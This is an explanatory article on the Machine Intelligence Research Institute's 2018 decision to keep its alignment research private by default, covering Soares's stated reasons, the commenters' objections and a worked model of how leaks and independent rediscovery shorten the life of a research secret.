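# MIRI's 2018 decision to keep its AI research private by default

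## What did MIRI decide in 2018?

On 22 November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research non-profit in Berkeley, California, announced that it would keep most of its research results private. Nate Soares (2018), then its executive director, explained the change in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, a post that several MIRI staff wrote together and he endorsed. He called research under the new policy "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that MIRI would keep results internal unless it decided to release them.

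MIRI is concerned with the danger from AI that is more capable than people. MIRI (2017) gave its mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world. Most of its writing concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. MIRI worked on alignment, which means making such a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Researchers distinguish alignment from capabilities, or what AI systems can do, but an idea found while working on alignment may also make AI systems more powerful. That possibility was among MIRI's reasons for secrecy.

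Soares counted only three other teams dedicated to the technical problems of alignment, at UC Berkeley, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. MIRI has since changed its strategy, and in 2024 it expected policy and communications to take priority over research.

### Deconfusion and agent foundations

MIRI's research did not look much like other AI research, and Soares thought it made little sense without the idea he called deconfusion, which meant making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. A ten-year-old cannot explain why eight plus infinity is still infinity, or what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides of that equation, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. A twenty-year-old who has learned the later concepts can, despite being a much weaker mathematician than the people who developed them.

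Soares thought the study of alignment was still stuck where the study of infinity had been in 1700. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, reasons about a Go board, and nobody fears that it will take over the world. Soares could not say what it would mean for a system to reason about the real world instead, though that seems to be what would make one dangerous. He could not explain why a hunter-gatherer's muddled beliefs about a forest full of spirits seem to count as a picture of reality when a chessboard does not. Deconfusion research produces concepts or theorems that clear up questions of this sort, so the 2018 rule applied mostly to ideas.

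MIRI's older line of work of this kind goes by the name agent foundations, after a research agenda that MIRI published in 2014. Standard theories of rational choice picture an agent facing its environment from outside, much as a player faces a video game. A real AI would be part of the world it reasons about. It would be smaller than that world, it would have to reason about itself, and its parts might work at cross purposes. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), the researcher Scott Garrabrant sorted the resulting problems into four main areas:

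- Decision theory asks how an agent should work out the consequences of choices, including the ones it does not make.
- Embedded world-models concern how an agent can model a world that contains it.
- Robust delegation is the problem of building a highly capable agent that one can trust with a task.
- Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping a system's inner processes from pursuing goals of their own.

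The best-known result from this programme is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Mathematicians often say that a conjecture is "probably" true, but ordinary probability theory does not explain what they mean, because an ideal reasoner in that theory already knows everything that follows from its axioms. Garrabrant wanted the method's probabilities to become consistent with one another in the long run, and to be sensible about statements that look random to anyone without enough computing time. For example, if a number is too large to compute, the method should give roughly a 30% chance that its first digit is 1, since about 30% of such numbers begin with 1.

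Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* (2018) dates the key idea to a walk to work in February 2016. The idea was to treat the probabilities as prices in a market and imagine a gambler who sees each day's prices, bets whenever he likes and starts with finite wealth. Some gamblers could get infinitely rich from a reasoner that misjudged the random-looking statements, and others could do so from a reasoner whose probabilities never became consistent. A reasoner that no gambler can exploit therefore has both of the properties Garrabrant wanted. On the same day, he and his colleague Jessica Taylor showed that such a market exists, provided the gamblers' bets vary continuously with the prices.

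For much of the next six months, Garrabrant recalls, he and his colleagues were not sure they wanted to make logical induction public. In a passage that Soares quoted, Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, wrote that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure the result "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it, though it contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. She added that MIRI had done something similar, and in her view more extreme, with timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of rational choice. MIRI released the logical induction paper, by Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Taylor, on 12 September 2016 (MIRI 2016).

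The hesitation explains only part of the delay, because the team also spent those months cleaning up the theory. Neither recollection explains what the check for danger involved. Still, two insiders independently recall the group treating pure mathematics as possibly hazardous at least two years before it had a rule about it. By 2017 the habit was more firmly established. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI kept a new set of exploratory projects out of public view until at least late that year, and its *2017 in review* (2018) dates its growing practice of not disclosing results to "early 2017". In November 2018, MIRI introduced a general rule and explained it publicly.

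### The rule

Soares wrote that "most results discovered within MIRI" would from then on stay "internal-only unless there is an explicit decision" to release them, based "usually on a specific anticipated safety upside".

In most of computer science, researchers publish finished work unless there is a reason not to. MIRI reversed this default in 2018, keeping results private unless there was a reason to publish them. If another alignment team needed a MIRI theorem to get past an obstacle, for example, that would be a specific benefit to safety and a good case for release. A theorem that was merely interesting would ordinarily stay private, even if it was very likely harmless.

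The rule was looser than a ban, since "most" and "usually" leave room for exceptions. Release could also be limited, and MIRI might share a finding with the general public, with other closed safety groups, or only with groups strongly committed to security and the common good. Soares wrote that the research would eventually have to reach the people who build AI systems if it was to be of any use, but he set no deadline and expected "potentially very long delays".

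MIRI described the rule's scope inconsistently. Four days after the announcement, in a fundraising post, MIRI (2018) called it a policy for the new research directions it had begun in 2017. But Soares had written of "most of its research", and MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) refers to a policy for "our research overall". The wider reading is better, because MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) confirmed that the bulk of its other programmes was nondisclosed-by-default as well. In practice the rule most affected the 2017 directions, whose technical details Soares did not intend to distribute "anytime soon", while MIRI continued to publish papers on agent foundations.

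### The research directions of 2017

The new directions were a response to the way people build AI today. Almost every modern system learns by gradient descent. The computer measures how wrong the system's output is, adjusts each of its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The method works, but the builders cannot easily tell from the resulting numbers what the system is aiming at.

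Soares compared gradient descent to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced creatures that care about ice cream and video games and invent birth control. He feared that gradient descent could likewise produce a powerful system whose inner goals differ from the ones its developers trained it for.

He described the work itself only by its themes:

- MIRI was looking for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent, with transparency and alignment built in from the start. Optimization here means the search for whatever scores best on some measure. The new method would have to apply as broadly as gradient descent, but it would not have to match it for speed or ease of use.
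- It was trying to find parts of cognition "that can be very transparent as cognition", so that a person could follow them as thinking and not only as arithmetic. MIRI wanted to do this without going back to the AI of earlier decades, which ran on symbolic rules that people wrote by hand.
- It was running experiments on alignment problems that were deeper, in its view, than any that researchers had yet put into a computer environment.

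Soares also gave an example of the questions involved, asking whether there is a loophole-free way to put an upper limit on how much optimization happens inside an optimizer. Someone who could answer that might be able to guarantee that a system was not searching harder than its developers intended, or for something else.

The ideas came from Soares, his colleague Benya Fallenstein, and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the work about three years earlier. Unlike agent foundations, the new work meant building software to test the researchers' intuitions. They wrote much of the code in Haskell, a language in which each part of a program has a declared type (the kind of data it takes in and gives back) and the compiler rejects a program whose parts do not fit together. Type theory, the mathematics behind that check, also shaped how they thought about their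 code. The new work allowed MIRI to hire good engineers, whereas it had previously needed a rare sort of mathematician. Its recruits in 2018 included Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer.

None of the research was close to practical use. Soares guessed that most outsiders would find it of academic interest only, and he wrote that the algorithms under study would not be sorting cat pictures from other pictures any time soon. MIRI withheld the work because it was concerned about what others might eventually build on the underlying ideas. In 2018 outsiders had little besides the themes above by which to judge the programme, and in December 2020 MIRI reported that the programme had "largely failed".

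### What MIRI went on publishing

MIRI still published some research, and its main public work of 2018 was *Embedded Agency*, a series of posts by Garrabrant and Abram Demski. The series recast all of agent foundations as one problem, that nobody knows how to characterise good reasoning and decision-making for an agent embedded in its own environment. In a newsletter four days after Soares's post, MIRI (2018) called the series its new core introduction to the subject.

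Two more pieces of theory followed in 2020. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames drop the assumption that an agent has a fixed boundary with fixed inputs and outputs, and treat the boundary as depending on how one chooses to divide up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a framework for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner can consider. MIRI called these its most interesting public work of the year, but noted that its public work was generally "unrepresentative of our research as a whole".

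MIRI's published progress in 2018 fell short of forecasts in three of five categories. Early that year, Garrabrant forecast MIRI's progress in each category by the end of the year on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), leaving out work that MIRI did not expect to make public soon. When MIRI looked back, it rated its published work on decision theory 2 against a forecast of 3, embedded world-models 1 against 3, and robust delegation 1 against 2. Subsystem alignment and a category for everything else both rated 2, as forecast.

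MIRI warned against reading these ratings as a measure of its overall progress, because a larger share of its research had turned out to be non-public than Garrabrant expected. That may well be right, but readers outside MIRI could not tell how much of the shortfall came from secrecy and how much from slow work. The rule also left them without one of their few ways to judge MIRI's progress when MIRI decided not to publish such forecasts for 2019, saying it could not easily predict what it would disclose.

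### The size of the team and the news coverage

MIRI's research team was small but growing quickly. MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight researchers in two years and expected a ninth to start in February 2020, bringing the team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial. Its spending rose from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to just over $3.75 million in 2018.

The policy change made the news, despite MIRI's small size, because it went against the custom of the field. AI researchers routinely post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before any journal or conference has reviewed them. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called MIRI the first prominent research organisation "to stop openly publishing all of its findings", and described the move as the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about dangerous research.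 The headline went too far, since MIRI finished putting *Embedded Agency* online that same month. MIRI had also been withholding some of its research since early 2017.

Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios he thought it useful that someone had taken the step, "if only so that it generates data for the community" about the consequences. OpenAI, also a non-profit at the time, had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in the future. Clark said OpenAI was still in the early stages of acting on this.

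## What reasons did MIRI give?

Soares opened his case for the policy with five short reasons:

- MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster.
- Its ideas were still half-confused, and he doubted that sharing them in that state would help many people.
- It expected to reach the critical insights sooner if its researchers concentrated on research instead of exposition and felt no pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience.
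- Deconfusion might lead to capabilities insights. He thought it "not unreasonable to be anxious" about that, and MIRI had found that its researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about it.
- Even when such a worry turned out to be silly, it helped to postpone it. Researchers could tell their colleagues about an idea straight away, and MIRI would weigh the danger only before telling the wider world.

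Only the last two reasons concern danger. The others are about speed and usefulness, and would make some sense even for a group whose ideas were harmless. Six days after the announcement, Axios gave only one reason, that open publishing could help bring about an unchecked superintelligent machine. Clark (2018) gave a fuller account in his newsletter, *Import AI*, including the wish to spend less time on exposition and the case for working in isolation. Under the heading "Secrecy is not so crazy", he added that many AI researchers were privately considering when to stop publishing certain work.

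Soares wanted to convey what he believed "but not necessarily why", and he was not offering an argument that would lead any rational person in his position to make the same choice. He therefore gave little support for some of his premises, and a reader who does not already share them has little reason to adopt them.

### Research ahead of outreach

Soares thought AI developers could reach AGI as blindly as evolution reached human intelligence, without ever working out what words like "optimization" mean. If so, their confusion would not delay AGI, but it would leave them unable to aim it. MIRI was therefore in a hurry to clear up the confusion before AGI arrived, and nobody knew when that would be. Many of its staff were alarmed by how fast machine learning had recently been advancing.

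Recruiting others may be the best move for a group in a hurry, and MIRI had done a lot of it, more than a typical mathematics group would. By 2018, however, Soares believed that outreach made up a large majority of the work that people worried about AGI were doing worldwide, and that MIRI was better suited to research. He also thought that deconfusion is serial, meaning that researchers must clear up some confusions before they can clear up others, so adding researchers would help less than one might expect.

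Finally, Soares argued from history that small communities often produce this kind of progress, and that it spreads quickly once the concepts make sense. He recalled that in 1998 even serious people talked in circles about AI risk and made suggestions such as unplugging the machine. Twenty years later, he said, a fourteen-year-old could skip all that by reading *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He concluded that MIRI did not need to build an audience in advance.

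The history is weaker support than it seems, because small communities that thought hard for years and got nowhere leave few traces, so a list of successes doesn't show how often the approach works. The *Superintelligence* example also supports working in public to some extent, because the people who sorted out the early arguments about AI risk did much of it in public, where others could object.

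*On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to the announcement on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. The comments there contain some of the earliest reactions. Ben Pace, who helped run the forum, called the policy "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field of alignment research, but he thought it made sense for an organisation that had given up those goals for at least a few years.

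### Two kinds of insight

The worry about capabilities is the reason most people associate with the policy. Soares expected most of MIRI's impact to come from scenarios in which deconfusion eventually succeeds and gives AI researchers a clear understanding of how to build systems they can align. He used two analogies to describe what else that understanding might lead to.

The harmless possibility resembles interval arithmetic. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so most calculations with fractions contain small errors. A computer that keeps only three digits stores the square root of 2 as 1.41 and the square root of 3 as 1.73, and adds them to get 3.14. The true answer is about 3.146, but the user gets no warning of the error. Interval arithmetic instead stores a lower and an upper bound for each number. The first root lies between 1.41 and 1.42 and the second between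 1.73 and 1.74, so the sum must lie between 3.14 and 3.16.

That is a real discovery about how to do arithmetic, and it took careful thought, but it roughly doubles the work. Its only use is to guarantee a limit on the size of the error. Inventing it would not risk accelerating matrix multiplication, the operation on which modern AI systems spend most of their computing time. Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights turned out to be like this, it should distribute them as widely as possible, especially once they were easy to explain, so that capabilities researchers would adopt them.

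The worry is that alignment insights might resemble probability theory. Probability theory alone cannot sort pictures of cats from other pictures, and a programmer can build a system that does so without thinking much about probability. But the people who developed machine learning relied on probability and statistics to find their methods, and researchers still think about their algorithms in those terms. For instance, the usual way of scoring an image classifier's mistakes during training depends on the probability it gave to the right answer. A mathematician who worked on the foundations of probability could not have foreseen any of this. If alignment insights are similar, a theory that MIRI published to make AI safer might years later help someone make it more powerful. In that case, Soares thought it much less clear that wide distribution would do good.

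MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of insight it would get. Soares thought deconfusion was inherently unpredictable in this way, since it can take five or ten years to see what follows from an idea. So he wanted MIRI to be conservative about releases and expected long delays.

Uncertainty about whether an idea is dangerous favors keeping it private because MIRI could release it later but could not take it back once published. Without that difference, uncertainty could equally be a reason to publish. Soares did not put it in those words, though he did stress that MIRI's future staff would be better placed to decide. The drawback of waiting is that, if the idea is harmless, AI developers go without a safety tool in the meantime. Soares thought this drawback was small for the time being, because MIRI's results were not yet of practical use to anyone.

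Soares called it "quite plausible" that the research would produce dangerous results, and said there was strong historical precedent for deep scientific insights having unexpected practical uses. The precedent shows that this happens, but not how often, and a great many theorems never find a use. The 2017 research directions make the worry more credible, because people who want more powerful AI would obviously be interested in a general alternative to gradient descent, even if the first version was slow.

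### If AGI was already close

Soares acknowledged that the danger of publishing would largely disappear if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, because MIRI's ideas would have no time to filter into capabilities research. Many people at MIRI thought such short timelines at least plausible. But they disagreed among themselves and were unsure, and Soares was not comfortable with "a course of action that is safe only in worlds where timelines are short". Open publication would have been safe only in that case, so the policy guarded against the possibility that AGI was a long way off.

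Soares noted that if timelines were short, most of the good MIRI could do would come from results that applied directly to deep-learning systems. Other people were building those systems, so MIRI would have had to get its results to them quickly, and the precaution of keeping research private by default would make that harder. He did not discuss this difficulty. But the need to hurry, and so to save time on writing, would also be greatest if timelines were short, so the policy had some support whichever forecast was right.

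A commenter called "rk" described the underlying disagreement in a reply to Bensinger's post. On what rk called a "MIRI-ish" view, building AGI takes many fundamental insights and making it safe takes similar ones, so people working on either should be careful about what they share. On the other view, which rk associated with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, developers might reach AGI with methods much like today's, and research on aligning such systems would reveal little that mattered. rk asked whether someone unsure between the two views could support both by keeping fundamental work private and publishing the rest. That seems coherent, and it suggests that the worry about advancing capabilities is stronger for some research projects than for others.

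### "Walls within their own heads"

The argument that surprised Pace most was about the researchers. Soares wrote that many of them "flinch away from having insights" if they have not thought through how those insights might affect AI capabilities. They usually have not, because doing so takes a lot of mental effort. A person who expects to publish therefore avoids some lines of thought without quite deciding to.

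Soares believed that working in public would lead researchers to avoid a large area of research, which might contain most of the deep ideas MIRI was looking for. Alignment and capabilities research are closely related, and MIRI encouraged its researchers to treat an idea that might bear on both as possibly dangerous until they could show it was harmless. Researchers who held to that standard while working in public would have to avoid every idea that was only *probably* safe. Soares wanted them to develop their ideas first and consider publication afterwards.

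MIRI had already tried private-by-default research on a small scale, in closed retreats and closed rooms. Everyone there understood that nothing would be shared outside except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. Researchers, including Soares, reported that they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely there.

This is the only argument in the post that Soares supports with evidence from MIRI's own experience, and that evidence is weak. It consists of people's impressions of their own thinking, with no figures and no comparison of their output in closed and open settings. People who work in private because they expect it to help will probably feel that it helped. The later testimony of people who worked under the policy is a better test.

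MIRI caused some of this inhibition itself. Most computer scientists in 2018 had never learned to regard mathematics as a possible hazard, so they would not have felt it. MIRI could in principle have made its researchers less anxious instead of making the research private. Soares would presumably answer that the anxiety was reasonable, in which case the "walls" argument depends partly on the capabilities argument. The dependence is only partial because he also counted worries that turned out to be "paranoid or silly". Even an unfounded worry can stop someone from mentioning an idea, and under the new policy researchers could discuss the idea with colleagues before they knew whether the worry was justified.

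David Manheim, replying in the thread under Bensinger's post, said the argument resonated with him because biosecurity, the effort to prevent dangerous outbreaks and attacks, has a parallel problem. People in that field avoid publicly discussing how to prevent the threats they fear, because this could prompt bad actors to look into them. He noted that the issues were different. Biosecurity researchers fear people who want to do harm, whereas MIRI mainly feared ordinary AI researchers making ordinary progress. Manheim's point was that having to separate what one thinks about from what one discusses is a real burden. MIRI's policy still required this separation with outsiders, but it let colleagues talk to each other.

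### Focus

Soares also thought that privacy would help people concentrate, though he did not consider this a major reason on its own. He wrote that early scientific work has often come from people who were solitary or geographically isolated, and suggested that isolation lets them develop a new way of dividing up a subject without constantly translating it into the terms everyone else uses. He also thought it hard for people to appreciate how much attention they give to imagining others' reactions until they have spent a long time in a closed room where the conversation will stay private. Company founders report something similar about "stealth mode", in which they build a product before telling the public about it.

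Pace found this argument more persuasive than Soares did. In another comment under Bensinger's post, he called the section on focus "trivially correct" and said it had moved him towards thinking the policy quite sensible. He mainly cited a passage by the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck about working alone from 1945 to 1948. Grothendieck said those years gave him lasting confidence in his own ability, independent of any consensus. He thought many of his more brilliant contemporaries had done beautiful work but had remained limited by the assumptions around them.

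The passage is good evidence that solitude can help a mathematician, but weaker evidence for secrecy, because a person can work alone for three years and then publish everything. Stealth mode is closer to what MIRI did, but founders normally plan to end it with a launch, and MIRI set no end date.

### Faraday's notebooks

Soares argued that keeping MIRI's ideas private would not do much harm because other researchers could not use them right away. He drew a comparison with the history of electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered many electrical and magnetic phenomena in the nineteenth century, but he could convey his understanding only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and invented a mathematical language that expressed it in a few lines. Most practical scientists were better off waiting for Maxwell's equations than reading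 Faraday's notebooks. Soares thought MIRI's research at the time was at best like the notebooks.

Even MIRI's finished theories were of little use to practitioners, and Nate Soares, its executive director, said they were not supposed to be. Machine learning researchers did not use logical induction, for example. It excited him because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematics, even in principle. He knew of no academic venue in AI for a result of the form "we used to be confused about this and now we are a little less so". Such results usually sound obvious once stated, and he apologised for papers of his own that had failed to explain the original confusion. He concluded that readers were not getting much out of his explanations anyway, because people who had read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood its motives.

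While working on the new directions, he had found a solution to the original version of "tiling agents", the problem of how an agent can trust a successor that reasons the same way it does. He wrote that the paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", because he was following his own advice and not putting much time into papers.

The Faraday story is awkward for MIRI because Maxwell wrote the equations after reading Faraday, so the rough version did matter to at least one reader outside Faraday's laboratory. Under a nondisclosed-by-default rule, an outsider with Maxwell's gifts would have had nothing to read, and MIRI would have had to rely on its own staff to do what Maxwell did. Soares could fairly say that Faraday had no duty to promote his notebooks, but declining to promote them is a much milder policy than keeping them private.

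The claim that the ideas were too raw to be useful is also in some tension with the claim that they were too dangerous to release. The two are compatible if the danger lies years ahead, as Soares thought, but they apply at different stages. As a theory gets clearer, it stops being too raw to use, and the risk that someone will use it to advance AI capabilities grows. So the case for privacy would rest more and more on the capabilities worry as the research succeeded.

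### Choosing whom to tell

Privacy also let MIRI see where an idea led before deciding whether to develop it, with the aim of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which Bostrom and others call differential technological development. MIRI could also choose who saw each finding. Soares was willing to share results before they were fully distilled if a trustworthy project with a strong interest in deconfusion came along.

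He accepted that waiting had drawbacks, since MIRI would have to release its findings eventually. The later it released something, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely it was that someone would waste effort rediscovering it.

A commenter named TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on limiting what AI agents do, wrote under Bensinger's post that it would be frustrating to end up duplicating MIRI's insights, though he understood the policy and thought it might be beneficial. Another commenter, John Maxwell, gave a reason to mind duplication less. He reported that NASA has had three independent teams write the same software and settled disagreements between the versions by majority vote, because all three are unlikely to make the same mistake. He thought separate alignment teams might catch each other's errors in a similar way. The teams would have to compare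 their work to get that benefit, and under MIRI's policy they might not be able to for a long time.

### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights.
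- MIRI would get less useful feedback from visitors, remote scholars and other scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping secrets would bring social costs and extra administration.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would try to offset some of the damage to recruitment, mainly through events such as its 4.5-day workshops for computer scientists, and he was not very worried about slowing down other researchers. He expected MIRI to bear the remaining drawbacks in full. He wrote that losing collaboration with the few outsiders who cared about the same problems was a real drawback "not worth dismissing", and he invited them to get in touch or join MIRI.

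Soares wrote that, years earlier, the drawbacks of such a policy had kept MIRI from adopting it for most of its research. By 2018, he wrote, outreach felt less like MIRI's particular strength than it had before a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, and money was less of a constraint. According to Clark, MIRI had received millions of dollars in 2017 from people who had made money on the rise of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Soares expected the policy to speed up research considerably, even after accounting for its drawbacks.

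Donald Hobson, another commenter under Bensinger's post, thought the analysis had left out trainees. He argued that if AGI was still some way off, many of the people who would make the breakthroughs had not yet entered the field. Someone who might join MIRI in five years would be reading its published work now, and would arrive having already thought along the right lines. Soares's point about recruitment covers part of this, but he was writing about finding and assessing researchers, not about how people become researchers.

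### Which reasons depend on secrets staying secret?

Some of MIRI's reasons depend more than others on the secrecy working. Secrecy could fail through leaks, if members talk, change jobs, get careless or have ideas stolen. It could also fail if outsiders reach the same ideas on their own. The table covers the extreme case of each, where every idea leaks or outsiders soon find every idea themselves.

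| Reason for privacy | If every idea leaks | If others soon find every idea |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the time that writing for outsiders takes | Survives | Survives |
| Working without an outside audience in mind | Mostly survives, unless outsiders start asking about what they have heard | Survives |
| Early ideas are of little use to outsiders | Survives | Weakens, since outsiders that close to an idea could have used it |
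| Letting researchers think without "walls" | Fails once researchers expect leaks | Loses its point, since researchers would have less to fear from their own ideas |
| Keeping insights out of capabilities research | Fails | Fails, apart from a short delay |
| Choosing whom to tell, and when | Fails | Fails |

The hurry is not in the table because it supports any policy that speeds up research, whether or not the policy involves secrets.

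The "walls" argument differs from the others because it depends on what researchers believe. If they trust that their ideas will stay private, they relax, even if the ideas are leaking. A group could therefore get the full benefit of feeling private for years without protecting anyone. If the researchers learned about the leaks, they would lose that benefit, since telling a colleague would again amount to telling the world.

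The reasons that hold up are mostly about time and attention, and they support a milder rule than the one MIRI adopted. MIRI could have saved both by posting rough notes instead of polished papers and ignoring the response. Hobson proposed something close to this, because he thought dedicated readers would work through even rough scraps. But he added that MIRI should first understand an area well enough to be confident that the material was safe. The capabilities argument matters for this condition, because Soares thought that gaining such confidence could take many years.

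## What did the policy assume about leaks and independent discovery?

Some of MIRI's reasons depend on its research staying secret, and Soares wrote very little about whether it would. He mentioned independent discovery once, as a drawback of waiting, and the harm he named was wasted effort. He did not discuss theft, staff who leave, or information security. He came closest when he listed "logistical overhead" among the costs of keeping research private, and when he said a project would need "an adequate security mindset" before MIRI shared half-finished results with it.

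It is fair to call it wasted effort when another alignment team rediscovers a MIRI result. If an AI company rediscovers it, MIRI also loses the ability to keep the idea out of capabilities research. Soares did not mention that possibility, but a MIRI employee later gave a concern of this kind as the reason for the whole policy. In a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), the employee wrote that MIRI had closed its research by default years earlier for fear of accelerating progress toward artificial superintelligence.

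It is easier to see why Soares left out theft. He was worried about ordinary AI researchers who might read a paper and build on it, and they do not normally steal unpublished research. Axios reported the policy alongside a debate among AI researchers about malicious uses of AI, but Soares's argument does not depend on anyone being malicious.

### What had to be true

For the policy to keep dangerous insights out of capabilities research, three things had to be true, and Soares did not state any of them outright:

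- The insights were rare, so a capable group working nearby would probably miss a given one in any given year.
- Few outside groups were working nearby.
- About 20 people could hold the insights for years.

Soares's reading of history somewhat supports the idea that the insights were rare. He pointed out that Archimedes did useful work in both branches of calculus by intuition, long before anyone had a formal method to pass on. But Archimedes had very few competitors, and when the formal method came in the seventeenth century, Newton and Leibniz each found it independently.

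Soares also gave four reasons why MIRI in particular could make progress in 2018. Three of them would not have helped a rival much: MIRI's record with this kind of research, its staff's taste for foundational questions, and research intuitions that its staff found increasingly easy to pass on and make concrete. The fourth was the boom in deep learning. He thought contact with an active practical field tends to produce ideas, and he called 2018 an unusually easy time to look for a theory of alignment. Everyone could benefit from the boom, and most AI researchers had more contact with deep learning than MIRI did.

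Soares had better grounds for thinking that few others were close to the same discoveries. He knew of only three other dedicated alignment teams, and he reported that most people in the field looked at MIRI "kind of funny" when it got excited about results like logical induction. He also believed that developers could reach AGI without clarifying the concepts MIRI was working on. If so, they had no pressing reason to try.

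An idea is dangerous to publish only if it would help people build more powerful AI, but the more it would help them, the more they stand to gain by finding it themselves. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent that would apply just as broadly. An idea like that is worth hiding for years only if it is hard to find but easy to use once someone explains it. Soares thought that deconfusion often works this way, as in his example of infinity. So the assumptions are compatible, but they fit some ideas much better than others. They fit a trick that speeds up training poorly, for example, because many well-funded groups are already looking for one.

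Soares offered the least support for the assumption about insiders. Some of MIRI's arrangements would have helped prevent leaks. Researchers had to be in Berkeley to work on the projects MIRI found most exciting. MIRI took on 6 interns and 30 summer fellows in 2018, but Soares recommended those programmes to mathematicians interested in agent foundations research, which MIRI was still publishing, rather than to programmers interested in the new directions.

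Hiring, however, made leaks more likely. MIRI (2017) planned to add around ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers, and Soares was looking for people as capable as the best programmers at Google. AI companies wanted the same people, so some of MIRI's engineers would probably later join one.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much depends on these assumptions. It is only an illustration, with invented rates, and MIRI published nothing like it.

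Suppose *k* outside groups could each find an idea at a rate of *r* per year, and *n* insiders who know it each leak it at a rate of *q* per year. If these rates stay constant and do not affect one another, the secret ends at a rate of *kr* + *nq* per year, so it lasts 1/(*kr* + *nq*) years on average.

MIRI expected to have a research team of 20 by early 2020. With *n* = 20, *q* = 1%, *r* = 5% and one outside group, the secret would end at a rate of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 per year, so it would last four years on average. These rates are fairly favorable to the policy. On average, a single insider would keep the idea for a century, and a single outside group would need 20 years to find it.

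| Outside groups that could find the idea | Average life of the secret | Average life if nobody ever leaked | Chance that a leak comes before a rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 20 years | 80% |
| 10 | 1.4 years | 2 years | 29% |
| 100 | 10 weeks | 10.4 weeks | 4% |

Leaks matter a lot when few outside groups are close to the idea. With one such group, preventing all leaks would make the secret last five times as long. With a hundred, it would add about three days, because one of them would find the idea within months anyway. The risks of a leak and of independent discovery are equal at four outside groups, where *kr* and *nq* are both 0.20.

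Good security could have made much difference to MIRI only if it was right that nobody else was close to the same discoveries. Soares said little about security, even though his other beliefs made it important.

How long a secret lasts also varies widely around these averages. With one outside group, the chance that a secret lasts *t* years is e^(−0.25*t*). Half of such secrets would come out within 2.8 years, and about 8% would last ten. Soares thought it could take five or ten years to see what follows from an insight, so a typical secret in this example would come out before MIRI knew whether it was dangerous.

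With twenty insiders each leaking at a rate of 1% a year, a secret would last only five years on average, even with no outside groups. For it to last ten years on average with one outside group, each insider could leak at a rate of no more than 0.25% a year, or once in 400 years.

Conjecture, an alignment company, made a similar calculation when it published its own rules for handling dangerous information. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, there is a 74% chance that all of them will. That falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. Conjecture concluded that anything it told the whole company would get out.

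Conjecture's figures do not specify a time period, although it noted separately that people find it easier to keep a secret for one month than for ten years. The two calculations agree if one accounts for time. Someone with a 1% chance of leaking each year has about a 90% chance of keeping a secret for a decade, which matches the least reliable of Conjecture's three cases.

MIRI's growth would also have shortened the time its secrets lasted. It had about 11 researchers at the end of 2017. With 11 insiders and one outside group, a secret would last a little over six years on average, and with 20 insiders it would last four. The number of insiders should include former staff, since they still know what they learned. But not every researcher knew every result, and a secret that only five people know would last ten years on average.

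Soares thought that publishing was dangerous mainly if AGI was a long way off, but that is also when a secret has to last longest. If AGI is 25 years away, keeping an idea quiet for four years still leaves capabilities researchers 21 years to use it. The delay could help if MIRI worked quickly enough to finish a theory of alignment before anyone exploited the dangerous parts.

### What the calculation leaves out

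The formula treats an idea as either secret or public, but people often reveal only part of an idea. A competitor who hears that a problem has a solution, or that a respected group has dropped one approach for another, may save months of work. A hint like that would raise *r* without ending the secret. If it doubled *r* for ten outside groups, the secret's average life would fall from about 17 months to 10.

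Conjecture counted it as a leak if outsiders learned that it was interested in using a published technique to train networks faster. By that standard, Soares leaked a little in 2018 when he told readers that MIRI believed it had a chance of finding an alternative to gradient descent, and that its researchers thought about their code in terms of type theory. But partial leaks can be less serious than the formula implies, since an insider may tell one friend who tells nobody else.

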